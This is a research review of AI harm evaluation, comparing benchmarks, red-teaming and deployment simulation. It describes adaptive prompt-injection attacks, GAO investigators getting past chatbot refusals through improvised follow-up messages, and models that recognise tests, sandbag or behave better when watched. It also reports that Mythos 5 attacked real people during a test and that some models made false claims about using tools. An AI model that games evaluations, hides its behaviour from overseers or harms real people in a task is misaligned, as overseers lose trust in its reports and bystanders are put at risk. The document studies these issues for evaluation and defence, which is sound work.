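Public attacks do end up in training data. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) lists the Anthropic attacks, AdvBench and HarmBench among its sources for training a safety classifier. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a Polish safety classifier, compared six public benchmarks with the classifier's training data and had to reject two. The training data directly included the ordinary and adversarial test items of one benchmark, PL-Guard. The check matched only identical text, ignoring capitals and spacing, so it would have missed paraphrases.

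These examples concern classifiers. Outsiders cannot run the same check on chatbots because the companies that make them rarely publish the training data. Training on published attacks can make a model safer if the model learns to refuse a whole class of dangerous requests, but learning only the published wordings just raises its score.

Real improvement surely explains some of the rise. Safety training has also made some models, such as GPT-5-Mini, harder for live attackers to break, and memorising old attacks is unlikely to have done that.

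### Attacks fitted to one model

The 2022 crowdworkers adapted their later messages to those particular models' replies. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) raises this as a general objection to test items that people write against a live model. The writers may concentrate on a few of that model's weaknesses, and the finished set may overemphasise rare events.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how much the choice of "adversary" model matters when a test is filtered to remove the questions that model finds easy. They filtered four tests of language understanding and commonsense reasoning with each of 18 adversaries, then tested all 18 models on each filtered set. The filtering program trained many weak classifiers on the adversary's internal representations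 of the questions, discarded any question that enough classifiers answered correctly, and repeated the process on the rest.

Stronger adversaries generally produced harder tests. On one test, most models had answered 80% to 90% of the questions correctly, but after the questions were filtered with the strongest adversary, no model got more than 45%, which was only slightly better than guessing. The ranking of the models also changed with the adversary. Some of these changes were noise, because the filtered scores were so close that a few questions could move a model several places. But models did much worse when they were built on the same pretrained model as the adversary, which looks like a real bias.

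Filtering also favoured questions on which human annotators had disagreed about the right answer. This could be a serious problem for tests of harm, because people often disagree about what is harmful. A set of attacks chosen because they worked may include an unusually large share that produced borderline answers which one judge happened to call harmful.

Phang and colleagues had less evidence about items written by people. Two such sets, ANLI and AdversarialQA, seemed especially hard for the models that the writers had been trying to fool, but the researchers drew no strong conclusion from only two sets. None of the tests concerned harm, and all had labelled correct answers. If the bias carries over to harm tests, other companies' models would have passed more of the Anthropic attacks, even in 2022, than Anthropic's models of that year and their close relatives.

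### How to separate the explanations

The three explanations predict different results on tests that an evaluator could run.

| Test | If models trained on the attacks | If the attacks were fitted to the old models | If models really improved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unpublished attacks from the same 2022 collection, replayed on a new model | Lower pass rate than on the published attacks | Same pass rate | Same pass rate |
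| Published attacks replayed on another company's 2022 model | Low pass rate | High pass rate | Low pass rate |
| New crowdworkers attack the new model under the 2022 instructions | More successes than the replay suggests | More successes than the replay suggests | Few successes |

No single row is enough, and the true answer is probably a mixture. The test in the second row is the easiest to run, if the other company's model is still available and was trained before the attacks were published. The test in the first row requires that somebody withheld some attacks from publication. The unpublished attacks by Anthropic's own staff would be a poor substitute, because they may have been harder to begin with.

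A medical benchmark provides evidence that comparing scores on public and private items can detect blatant memorisation. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical advice, has published 30% of its cases and kept 70% private. To show what contamination would look like, it included two systems built to cheat. One received the public cases and the experts' recommendations along with every question, and the other was a small open model trained further on the public cases. Both were nearly perfect on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. The gap would probably be much smaller for a model trained on paraphrases, or on thousands of other attacks as well.

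### Attackers who may adapt

Some of the best measurements of what replayed attacks miss come from studies of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The attack succeeds if the agent follows them. Prompt injection differs from harmful answers in chat, where the user is the attacker, but it allows an unusually direct comparison of fixed and adaptive attacks because researchers can run both against the same defence.

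He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with no defence and with each of seven published defences. In each condition, they took the highest success rate among the fixed attacks and the highest among six adaptive attacks. On average, this rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks than for fixed ones.

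These figures probably overstate the effect of adaptation. The researchers tested the fixed attacks on 420 cases but, to save computing time, tested the adaptive attacks on only 40, which they call a "vulnerable subset". The fixed attacks might well have done better on those 40 too. Taking the highest of six success rates also biases the result upward when each rate comes from so few cases. If all six attacks had a true success rate of 30% and their errors were independent, the highest measured rate would average about 39%. The same bias affects the fixed attacks, but with 420 cases the random error is less than a third as large. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases would show how much of the gap remains.

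*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models. The attack program used a language model to revise the planted text over six rounds, with each version's success rate as the only feedback. Four of the defences gave these results on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Success rate of the fixed attack | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
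| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

The best defence depends on the kind of attack. PIGuard ranks first against the fixed attack, which never succeeded against it, but third against the adaptive one. A buyer who relied on the fixed-attack result would have chosen a defence that let through more than four times as many adaptive attacks as DRIFT did. PIGuard also stopped the agent from completing many ordinary tasks, so it had a drawback even against the fixed attack.

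A fixed attack's low success rate may also have little to do with the defence. The fixed attack worked 0.3% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence installed, so any defence would have looked excellent on that model.

The adaptive rate depended heavily on how fully the user specified the task. With PIGuard installed, the attack succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user spelled out the whole task and 54.2% when the agent had to work out what to do from the material it read, for example when the user asked it to do everything on an online to-do list. The 28.0% average therefore partly reflects the benchmark's mix of tasks, and Ma and colleagues think real users more often give the vaguer kind of instruction.

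In a few cases, mostly with weak defences, the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the fixed one. Ma and colleagues attribute this to their requirement that the program's final attack differ from every attack it had started with, which prevented it from reusing the fixed attack when that worked better. A real attacker could use either, so the higher of the two success rates is the better estimate of the risk.

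Other adaptive methods did badly for reasons unrelated to this rule. With no defence, the best of four earlier methods succeeded 23.1% of the time on GPT-4o-mini under the same budget. The fixed attack succeeded at least 43% of the time on every type of task. An adaptive attack can be weaker than a good fixed one, so a low success rate for an adaptive attack may reflect a poor attacker.

Even so, the general direction is well established. Ma and colleagues report that Nasr and colleagues had already found that strong adaptive attackers could defeat many published defences. Some defences do hold up. In a study by He and colleagues, two models were trained against a simulated attacker that earned extra reward for variety. Six adaptive attacks then succeeded on average only 2.92% of the time against one model and 3.75% against the other. Those are the developers' own results, and a new attacker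 might find a weakness that the six attacks missed.

### Covert tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok by trying to obtain plans for either a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, the prompts triggered safeguards on all four platforms, including refusals, deleted content and suspended accounts. The investigators bypassed these safeguards every time and obtained feasible information for an attack in less than 12 hours per platform.

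The investigators tried fixed attacks before adaptive ones, which makes their test an informal comparison of the two. According to the full report, as described in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), they began with prompts that other organisations and researchers had already written, and all four chatbots refused. They then improvised, basing each new message on the chatbot's last answer, and succeeded on every platform. A benchmark made of the prewritten prompts would have given all four chatbots a perfect score.

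The sample is very small. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO ran each test once and assigned each platform at random to one of the two scenarios. If the tests were independent, four successes in four would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with any true success rate from about 40% to 100%. The same team ran all the tests, however, so they were not fully independent. For a single platform, one success in one test is compatible with any rate above 2.5%. The tests show that people with a few hours could break each platform at least once, but they cannot rank the four products, because GAO did not disclose which platform gave which result and no platform faced both scenarios.

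The companies' replies show how much the failure rate depends on whether one counts single answers or whole attempts. By Brinsa's account, OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's answers and judged that three fell short of its current policy. That is a failure rate of 0.9% per answer, although the attempt succeeded completely by GAO's standard. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that a company representative told GAO that a third of the answers to more than 300 prompts were benign, a third were refusals and a third steered the user towards something less harmful. A scorer that grades one answer at a time will miss answers that look harmless alone but supply part of a plan.

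GAO also scored answers better than most benchmarks do. Its investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and a specialist from the electricity industry, visited suggested locations and checked whether buying the materials would alert the authorities. They built nothing, and Brinsa notes that they could not verify every step. GAO acknowledged that the information was not new, but said the chatbots had assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. Anthropic objected to the comparison between models, and all four companies said their products had improved since the tests. Only another round of live testing could confirm this, because the prewritten prompts had already failed in the spring.

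### Repeatability and freshness

Recorded sets are useful mainly because they test every model on the same items, which removes differences between attackers and makes comparisons more precise. If two models' results on single items have variance σ² and correlation ρ, the difference between their average scores on *n* shared items has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ)/*n*. With a correlation of 0.5, shared items give the same precision as twice as many items drawn separately for each model. Evaluators can also keep the answers and score them again when a better judge becomes available.

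Live attackers provide none of this, and even the same team will have learned something between testing one model and the next. But they can find weaknesses that nobody had thought of when the attacks were recorded, and this advantage grows as the recorded set ages.

Evaluators can keep some items private, as NOHARM does. This guards against training on the test, but private attacks still become outdated, and outsiders cannot check them for mistakes. The protection also weakens with use, because testing a model through its developer's own service requires sending the developer the prompts.

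Renewing the set deals with its age more directly. *Dynabench* (2021) describes a platform where people write new items while a current model answers them. It also reports that this takes more work as models improve. In the later rounds of ANLI, fewer than one in ten crowdworker attempts produced a confirmed error, and in another project each valid item took longer to write when the model was stronger. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of prompt-injection detectors, proposes testing on attacks created after a model's training data ends, so that the model cannot have memorised them.

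Scores on a renewed set also can't be compared directly with earlier scores. If the pass rate drops from 93% to 70%, the new items may just be harder. Running some older models on the new set would restore the comparison. Phang and colleagues' results suggest collecting the new attacks against several unrelated models, so that no single company's model is at a special disadvantage.

Another compromise is to keep the attacking program constant rather than the attacks. AutoDojo does this by using the same procedure to generate new attacks for each defence. Its results are repeatable only while the language model that writes the attacks stays the same, and Ma and colleagues expect a more capable model to succeed more often. They have also published a library of the attacks AutoDojo found, which will become outdated like any other recorded set.

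Evaluators can state the attacker's budget with each result, whichever kind of attack they use. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, lists attack budgets among the ways safety benchmarks differ. AutoDojo's program had six rounds for each attack goal. By Brinsa's account, GAO's investigators would have stopped trying on a platform after 24 working hours, and they needed less than half that time on all four.

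## Both kinds of test and behaviour in use

A developer can observe how often ordinary users encounter harmful output only after releasing the model. OpenAI has tried to predict this rate before release, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested one set of applications with fixed prompts, with red-teamers and with people doing ordinary tasks. Both projects give some idea of how closely the usual tests reflect behaviour in use.

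### Replaying past conversations

For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations and had a newer model write the next answer. They call this deployment simulation, and it has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent traffic. Keep the conversation up to each message and discard the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model answer each message.
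3. Search the answers automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a judge's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and count the cases. The share of answers with a given misbehaviour is the predicted rate.
5. After release, run the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' software. People planning crimes might well use temporary chats or opt out of data sharing, so the sample probably underrepresents them.

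The researchers counted 20 behaviours. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate, help with violent crime, unsafe answers about self-harm, and answers that reinforce a user's delusions. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as stating something as fact when the model's own reasoning indicates it is false. GPT-5 was the judge and labelled only the last answer in each conversation.

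The same judge scored the simulated and the real answers, so a good match between them is no evidence that the judge was right. If the judge wrongly flagged even one in 10,000 harmless answers, that would add 10 cases per 100,000, which is more than the measured rate for self-harm. OpenAI had validated its judges for earlier system cards, but the researchers accept that the judges may be imperfect.

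### Predicted and observed rates

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumed that each behaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The other used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a static benchmark made of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. To turn a benchmark failure rate *x* into a predicted rate in use *q*, they fitted

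log *q* = α log *x* + β

separately for each category. Each line had only three points, one per earlier model, so these estimates are rough. The benchmark covers nine of the 20 behaviours.

The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Simulation's forecast | Benchmark's forecast | GPT-5.4 in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 110.2 |
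| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| False claims about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | Not covered | 206.8 |
| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | Not covered | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | Not covered | 35.2 |

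Over all 20 behaviours and three releases, the logarithms of the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. Part of that correlation comes from stable differences between behaviours, since models invent facts far more often than they promote extremism. Predicting changes is harder. The simulation correctly forecast that false claims about tools would triple, but it put calculator hacking at about a twentieth of its true rate. (In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something.)

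On average, the simulation forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour no better than assuming that rates would stay the same as the old model's. Each forecast was scored by how probable it made the observed counts, and the simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours. Many rates had hardly changed. The simulation's forecast was closer for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, and for three of the other nine. It was therefore most useful where the new model differed from the old one, which is also where a developer most needs a forecast.

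The simulation scored better than the benchmark in six of nine categories (*p* = 0.047), but this result is tentative. The researchers registered their forecasts in advance but improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, though before looking at the outcomes. They later corrected an error that had made the benchmark look worse, which raised *p* from 0.006 to 0.047, and they do not regard the corrected result as confirmatory.

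When the rate of disallowed content changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation correctly forecast whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases and the benchmark in 7. Three of the benchmark's six misses were on extremism, where every model had a failure rate of 0.0%, so the benchmark could not forecast any change. Without those three cases, the totals are 9 of 10 for the simulation and 7 of 10 for the benchmark, so saturation accounts for a good part of the gap. For smaller changes, neither test did much better than chance (8 of 14 for the simulation and 9 of 14 for the benchmark).

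Results on the benchmark and in real use sometimes moved in opposite directions. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the share of unsafe answers to the benchmark's sexual-content prompts fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while the rate in use rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. The simulation also forecast a fall. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, failures on violent wrongdoing more than doubled on the benchmark but fell by almost half in use, and the simulation correctly forecast the fall. One plausible reason is that the benchmark consists of earlier models' failures, so a new model can improve on those prompts while getting worse on others outside the benchmark.

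To find the source of the simulation's errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own real traffic, so any difference from its true rates had to come from the simulated environment, not from changes in what people asked. The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without the errors it caused, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

Tools are especially hard to simulate because an agent's actions depend on files and websites outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment on OpenAI employees' coding tasks, another model with access to the original conversation and a copy of the code simulated the tools' responses. When a GPT-5.4 judge was shown a real and a simulated continuation, it mistook the simulated one for the real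 one 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected by chance. OpenAI later simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra, which received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Researchers outside the company can try a weaker version with public data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and in 63.9% of comparisons they correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less. That seems surprisingly good for conversations that were two or three years old. But WildChat also came from ChatGPT users, so it might work less well for other companies' models.

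### What the simulation cannot cover

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing it, so finding nothing would be weak evidence that the failure doesn't occur. They suggest sampling more of the conversations likely to go wrong and weighting the results to correct for this. That would still miss failures that arise from a new ability, because nobody could have asked an older model to use it.

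The method is also of little use for studying adaptive attacks. Any attacker in the sampled conversations was responding to the old model, and the new model answers only once, so the simulation treats the attack as fixed. Simulating more turns brought no meaningful improvement in early trials, but those trials concerned rates in ordinary traffic, where attackers are few.

The researchers recommend keeping the traditional tests for stress-testing and for rare, severe harm. Their comparison did not include human red-teaming, so it cannot show whether a red team would have predicted the rates in use better than the benchmark did.

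### NIST's three levels of testing

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot that evaluated applications using both kinds of test and trials with ordinary users. Five organisations submitted seven applications for one or more of three tasks: planning travel, discussing television series without spoilers, and planning meals around dietary needs. These harmless tasks stood in for serious risks. A spoiler, for example, represented private or dangerous information that an application should withhold.

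Each application went through three levels of testing. In model testing, the pilot's version of a static benchmark, an engineer typically ran a script of three to eight prompts. Red-teamers tried to break the application's rules. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the red-teaming as an online exercise open to the public in September and October 2024. Field testers used the application for the task. *Reality Check* (2025) describes field testing as observing regular use under semi-controlled conditions, so it is closer to real use than the other two levels but still a test.

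Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 conversations, answering questions such as whether the information was out of date or the application had broken a rule. The application could break a rule by releasing prohibited information or withholding permitted information, so the score combines harmful output with over-refusal. In 15% of the cases where the question applied, annotators could not tell whether a rule had been broken. The red-teamers and field testers also filled in questionnaires, which differed between the two groups.

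The team combined all this in a measurement tree, described in *Branching Out*, by Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025). The leaves are the individual answers, converted to a risk scale from 0 to 10, and each point above them summarises the points below, so a reader can trace any overall score back to the answers behind it. For the television application, the annotators' score for field testing was 3.58 and the testers' own score was 5.00, which gave an average field-testing score of 4.29. This was also the application's overall score, which is the highest of the scores for the three levels.

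The table shows NIST's (2025) published results for three applications. Each column has a different application and task, so comparisons are meaningful only within a column.

| Measure | Travel | Television | Meals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All questions, fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| All questions, red team | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| All questions, field test | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Broken rules only, fixed prompts | 3.00 | 5.00 | 5.33 |
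| Broken rules only, red team | 3.87 | 5.40 | 4.24 |
| Broken rules only, field test | 3.42 | 3.26 | 2.50 |

Across all questions, the red-team and field-test scores differed by less than one point for each application. The fixed prompts gave much lower scores than either for travel and television, and a much higher score for meals. As a result, a different level of testing produced the overall score for each application.

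Comparing scores for broken rules is fairer because annotators asked about them at all three levels. Red-teaming gave a higher score for broken rules than field testing did for every application, as expected if attackers find more failures than ordinary users. The television application's field test came out worse overall only because its users found the answers unhelpful, incomplete and unsatisfying, which are real faults but ones a red team has no reason to look for.

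The high score for meals came from a script of eight prompts, one of which asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better". Greenberg and colleagues suggest that ordinary users may have missed problems the annotators noticed, that the application may handle scripted prompts badly, or that the script was unlike real requests. Missed problems explain little, because annotators also read the field-test conversations and gave them only 3.56, so the script itself seems a likelier cause.

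Greenberg and colleagues base the scores on 19 field testers, 51 red-teamers and 196 annotated sessions. They give no margins of error and decline to rank the models. A pilot this small can show that the procedure works and that one application may look quite different at each level, but not whether fixed prompts or red-teamers better predict ordinary use. The overall scores also depend on the choice to use the highest of the three level scores. Averaging them instead would lower the meal planner's score from 6.30 to about 4.2.

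### Tests that models recognise

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, both benchmarks and red teams may underestimate harm in use. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes models that deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities or appear more cooperative than they are.

Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable the usual tests are. They used GPT-5.2 on real conversations and on six groups of tests, covering mathematics, coding, cheating on tasks and scheming against developers.

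| Measure | Real conversations | Tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, asked directly, classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model's reasoning concerns how somebody will grade or oversee it | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The last row measures what OpenAI calls metagaming, which does not require the model to decide whether it is in a test. In simulated deployment, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. The model seems to have recognised tests mainly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The tests did not include lists of harmful requests or red-teaming exercises, but a standalone one-line request for bomb-making instructions probably looks as artificial as the tests that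 were used.

Recognition affects the result only if it changes behaviour. Suppose that a model would give harmful answers at rate *r* if it never suspected a test, but recognises a share *e* of the test items and behaves perfectly on those. If the recognised items are otherwise typical, the measured rate is

(1 − *e*) × *r*,

so the true rate is 1/(1 − *e*) times the measured one. That factor is 2 if the model recognises half the items and 10 if it recognises 90% of them. These are worst cases, because a model may suspect a test and behave no differently.

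Developers rarely publish how much evaluation awareness changes a model's behaviour. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal states during audits and found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% or less for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction, so readers cannot correct the audit results for it.

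A model that mistakenly believes it is being tested may be more dangerous in use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, studied a cybersecurity test in which an earlier model, Mythos 5, attacked real people who had nothing to do with the task. In replications, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. This belief was not the only cause of the attacks, since the model also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model thought the situation was simulated.

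A model's awareness that it is being tested also makes better test results harder to interpret. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment. METR wrote that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because developers could have trained them to avoid detection. METR believes tests before release cannot determine whether this has happened without deep access to a company's internal systems.

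Red-teaming may suffer less from this problem than benchmarks do when the aim is to predict how a model responds to real attacks. A model that treats every attacker as a possible tester will behave the same way towards a red-teamer and a criminal. The red team's result is misleading only if the model can tell the two apart, for example because real attackers hide their purpose better.

### Low rates in use and high rates under attack

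A model can be safe in nearly all ordinary conversations and still be easy to provoke into harmful output. GPT-5.4's results differ greatly between hard and ordinary prompts, even with no live attacker.

| Category | Unsafe answers to Challenging Prompts | Unsafe answers in use | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 0.014% | About 1,200 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 0.004% | About 350 |
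| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% | About 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.039% | About 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% | About 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.011% | None |

The ratios vary twentyfold. For non-violent wrongdoing, the supposedly hard prompts produced no measured failures, while ordinary users did get some unsafe answers.

Suppose that a share *s* of conversations come from determined attackers, who succeed at rate *A*, and that everyone else gets harmful answers at rate *B*. The rate in use is

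*s* × *A* + (1 − *s*) × *B*.

When *s* is tiny, *A* has little effect on the rate in use. If one conversation in 100,000 comes from an attacker and *B* is 20 per 100,000, the rate in use is 20.1 per 100,000 for a model that attackers break 10% of the time and 20.9 for one that they break 90% of the time. A developer would need to score about 25 million conversations with each model to distinguish that difference from chance. The plans that GAO's investigators obtained from four chatbots would not noticeably change such a count either.

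The rate in use measures harms that add up across many people, such as invented facts, harassment, and bad answers to people in distress. Most of those affected did not try to make the model produce harmful output. Even a low rate can mean many cases. At GPT-5.4's measured rate, a billion answers would include about 37,000 unsafe ones about self-harm.

An average over all users also hides who is affected. GPT-5.4 reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2 of every 100,000 answers. If one answer in 1,000 went to someone with such beliefs, and all the reinforcing answers were among those, then 5.2% of the answers these people received would reinforce their beliefs. A developer could estimate that rate by sampling conversations with people who seem to be in distress. Neither a red team nor an average over all traffic would measure it directly.

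The attack success rate is relevant to harms for which a single success may be enough, such as help with a weapon or a cyberattack. The victims are mostly people who never used the model, and their risk depends on how many capable attackers there are, how long they persist and whether the model's answers help them. The attack success rate measures only part of that risk. A 50% rate may lead to no harm if no serious attacker uses the model, while a 1% rate could be disastrous if thousands of people are trying.

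## Choosing what to measure

The right harm test depends on the claim its score has to support. An accurate report that a model refused 99% of the test requests does not establish that the model is safe. AI researchers have borrowed from the social sciences two ways of working out what a score can support, one that starts from the concept being measured and one that starts from the claim.

### From a concept to a number

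*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) divides measurement into four levels. The background concept is everything people mean by a word such as "toxicity". The systematised concept is one explicit definition of what to look for and how to combine the findings. The instruments are the tools and procedures that apply the definition, such as classifiers, annotator instructions and scoring rules. The measurements are the resulting numbers. GPT-3's toxicity result from 2020 is an example of how problems can arise at each level.

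| Level | GPT-3's result on RealToxicityPrompts | Possible problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background concept | Everything people mean by toxic language | People disagree about it |
| Systematised concept | Text rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion | Leaves out polite help with a crime |
| Instruments | The Perspective classifier, its training labels and the 0.5 threshold | The labelling instructions were looser than the definition |
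| Measurement | A toxicity probability of 0.50 | Readers may take the worst of 25 continuations for a typical one |

In Wallach and colleagues' example, a team wants to measure how much of a model's output demeans social groups. The team chooses the groups, then draws on linguistics and psychology to list patterns that demean people, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. Annotators count how often each pattern appears, and the total is the score. Someone who knows nothing about software can still object to the list. Disabled people, for instance, might point out that it leaves out describing them as "inspirational". They could hardly make this objection if the definition were only implicit in a classifier's training data.

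Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often don't define what they are measuring. Two popular tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, describe stereotypes only in broad terms, so their crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a factually true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. Anthropic's 2022 red team deliberately left harm undefined. That was sensible for discovering new kinds of harm, but it makes the resulting success rates hard to interpret.

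The four levels do not cover which outputs to sample, although Wallach and colleagues say that this choice also determines what a score means. An evaluator therefore also has to specify the estimand's population and conditions.

### Starting from the claim

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, begin with what somebody wants to say about a system. They distinguish a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly, from a construct, which is abstract. The further a claim goes beyond what the test measured, the more evidence it needs. Their main example is a set of science questions, but the approach works for harm too. Suppose that a model refuses 99% of the harmful requests in a benchmark. Its developer might make any of these claims:

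- "The model refuses nearly all requests of this kind." The test measured exactly this, so the developer only has to show that the prompts cover the subject well and that the result holds in the setting where people will use the model.
- "Red-teamers will break this model less often than its rivals." This is also measurable, but the benchmark did not measure it. The developer needs evidence that the benchmark predicts red-team results.
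- "The model is harmless." Harmlessness is a construct. The developer needs several measures of it that agree with one another and that do not simply follow something else, such as general capability.

Salaudeen and colleagues quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same benchmark can therefore be good evidence for a claim about a model's refusals but almost no evidence that the model is harmless.

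Wallach and colleagues start with a concept and build a new instrument to measure it. Salaudeen and colleagues also allow evaluators to start with an existing score and work back to whatever narrower claim it can support. This is more practical, since nobody can build a new test for every claim, but it lets a developer look at the results first and then choose a claim that fits them. Writing the claim down before running the test would prevent this. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, reduces the method to asking what a company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match.

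### Current practice

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About 78% included a definition of what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and the researchers give "harmlessness" as an example. Just 53.4% of the benchmarks came with any evidence that they measured what they were meant to. Only 8.1% concerned alignment, so these figures mostly describe tests of other qualities. The figures are also approximate because reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately.

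In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) looked only at safety benchmarks. They classified 210 of them by hand and describe their counts as indicative.

| Feature | Share of 210 safety benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| Uses fixed data | 89% |
| Tests only known risks with predefined triggers | 81% |
| Relies mainly or only on a pass-or-fail rate | 79% |
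| Tests isolated, single-turn exchanges | 68% |
| Bases its definitions on an established framework, regulation or standard | 38% |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 17% |
| Gives a principled reason for those levels | 7% |

Not all of these design features are faults. Fixed data makes models comparable, and a single-turn test suits a claim about single questions. But at least 57% of the benchmarks combine fixed data with single turns, and their scores are weak evidence of how a model would respond to an attacker who keeps trying. The lack of error margins that Bean and colleagues found seems more serious, because it weakens almost any comparison between models.

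### Benchmarks, red teams or real use first

One argument for putting standard benchmarks first is that a result nobody else can reproduce will not settle a dispute. A buyer, a regulator and a rival company can all run the same benchmark. Wallach and colleagues quote a complaint that the lack of standardised evaluation makes it extremely hard to compare the risks of AI systems. According to Salaudeen and colleagues, new methods that raise scores on several shared benchmarks also tend to help on new tasks. There is some evidence that harm results carry over too, since small open models ranked in nearly the same order on plain harmful requests as they did under automated attacks.

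But most of the evidence that gains carry over comes from capability tests, such as image recognition, where nobody is trying to make the system fail. An attacker looks for the requests on which the benchmark's prediction is wrong. Benchmarks also become less useful over time. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which were highly saturated.

The case for red-teaming first is that one reproducible success proves a model can give a dangerous answer. Human red-teamers also find failures that nobody had thought to list. Yu and colleagues classed only 33 of their 210 benchmarks as searching for new examples of known risks, and two as able to reveal entirely unforeseen risks.

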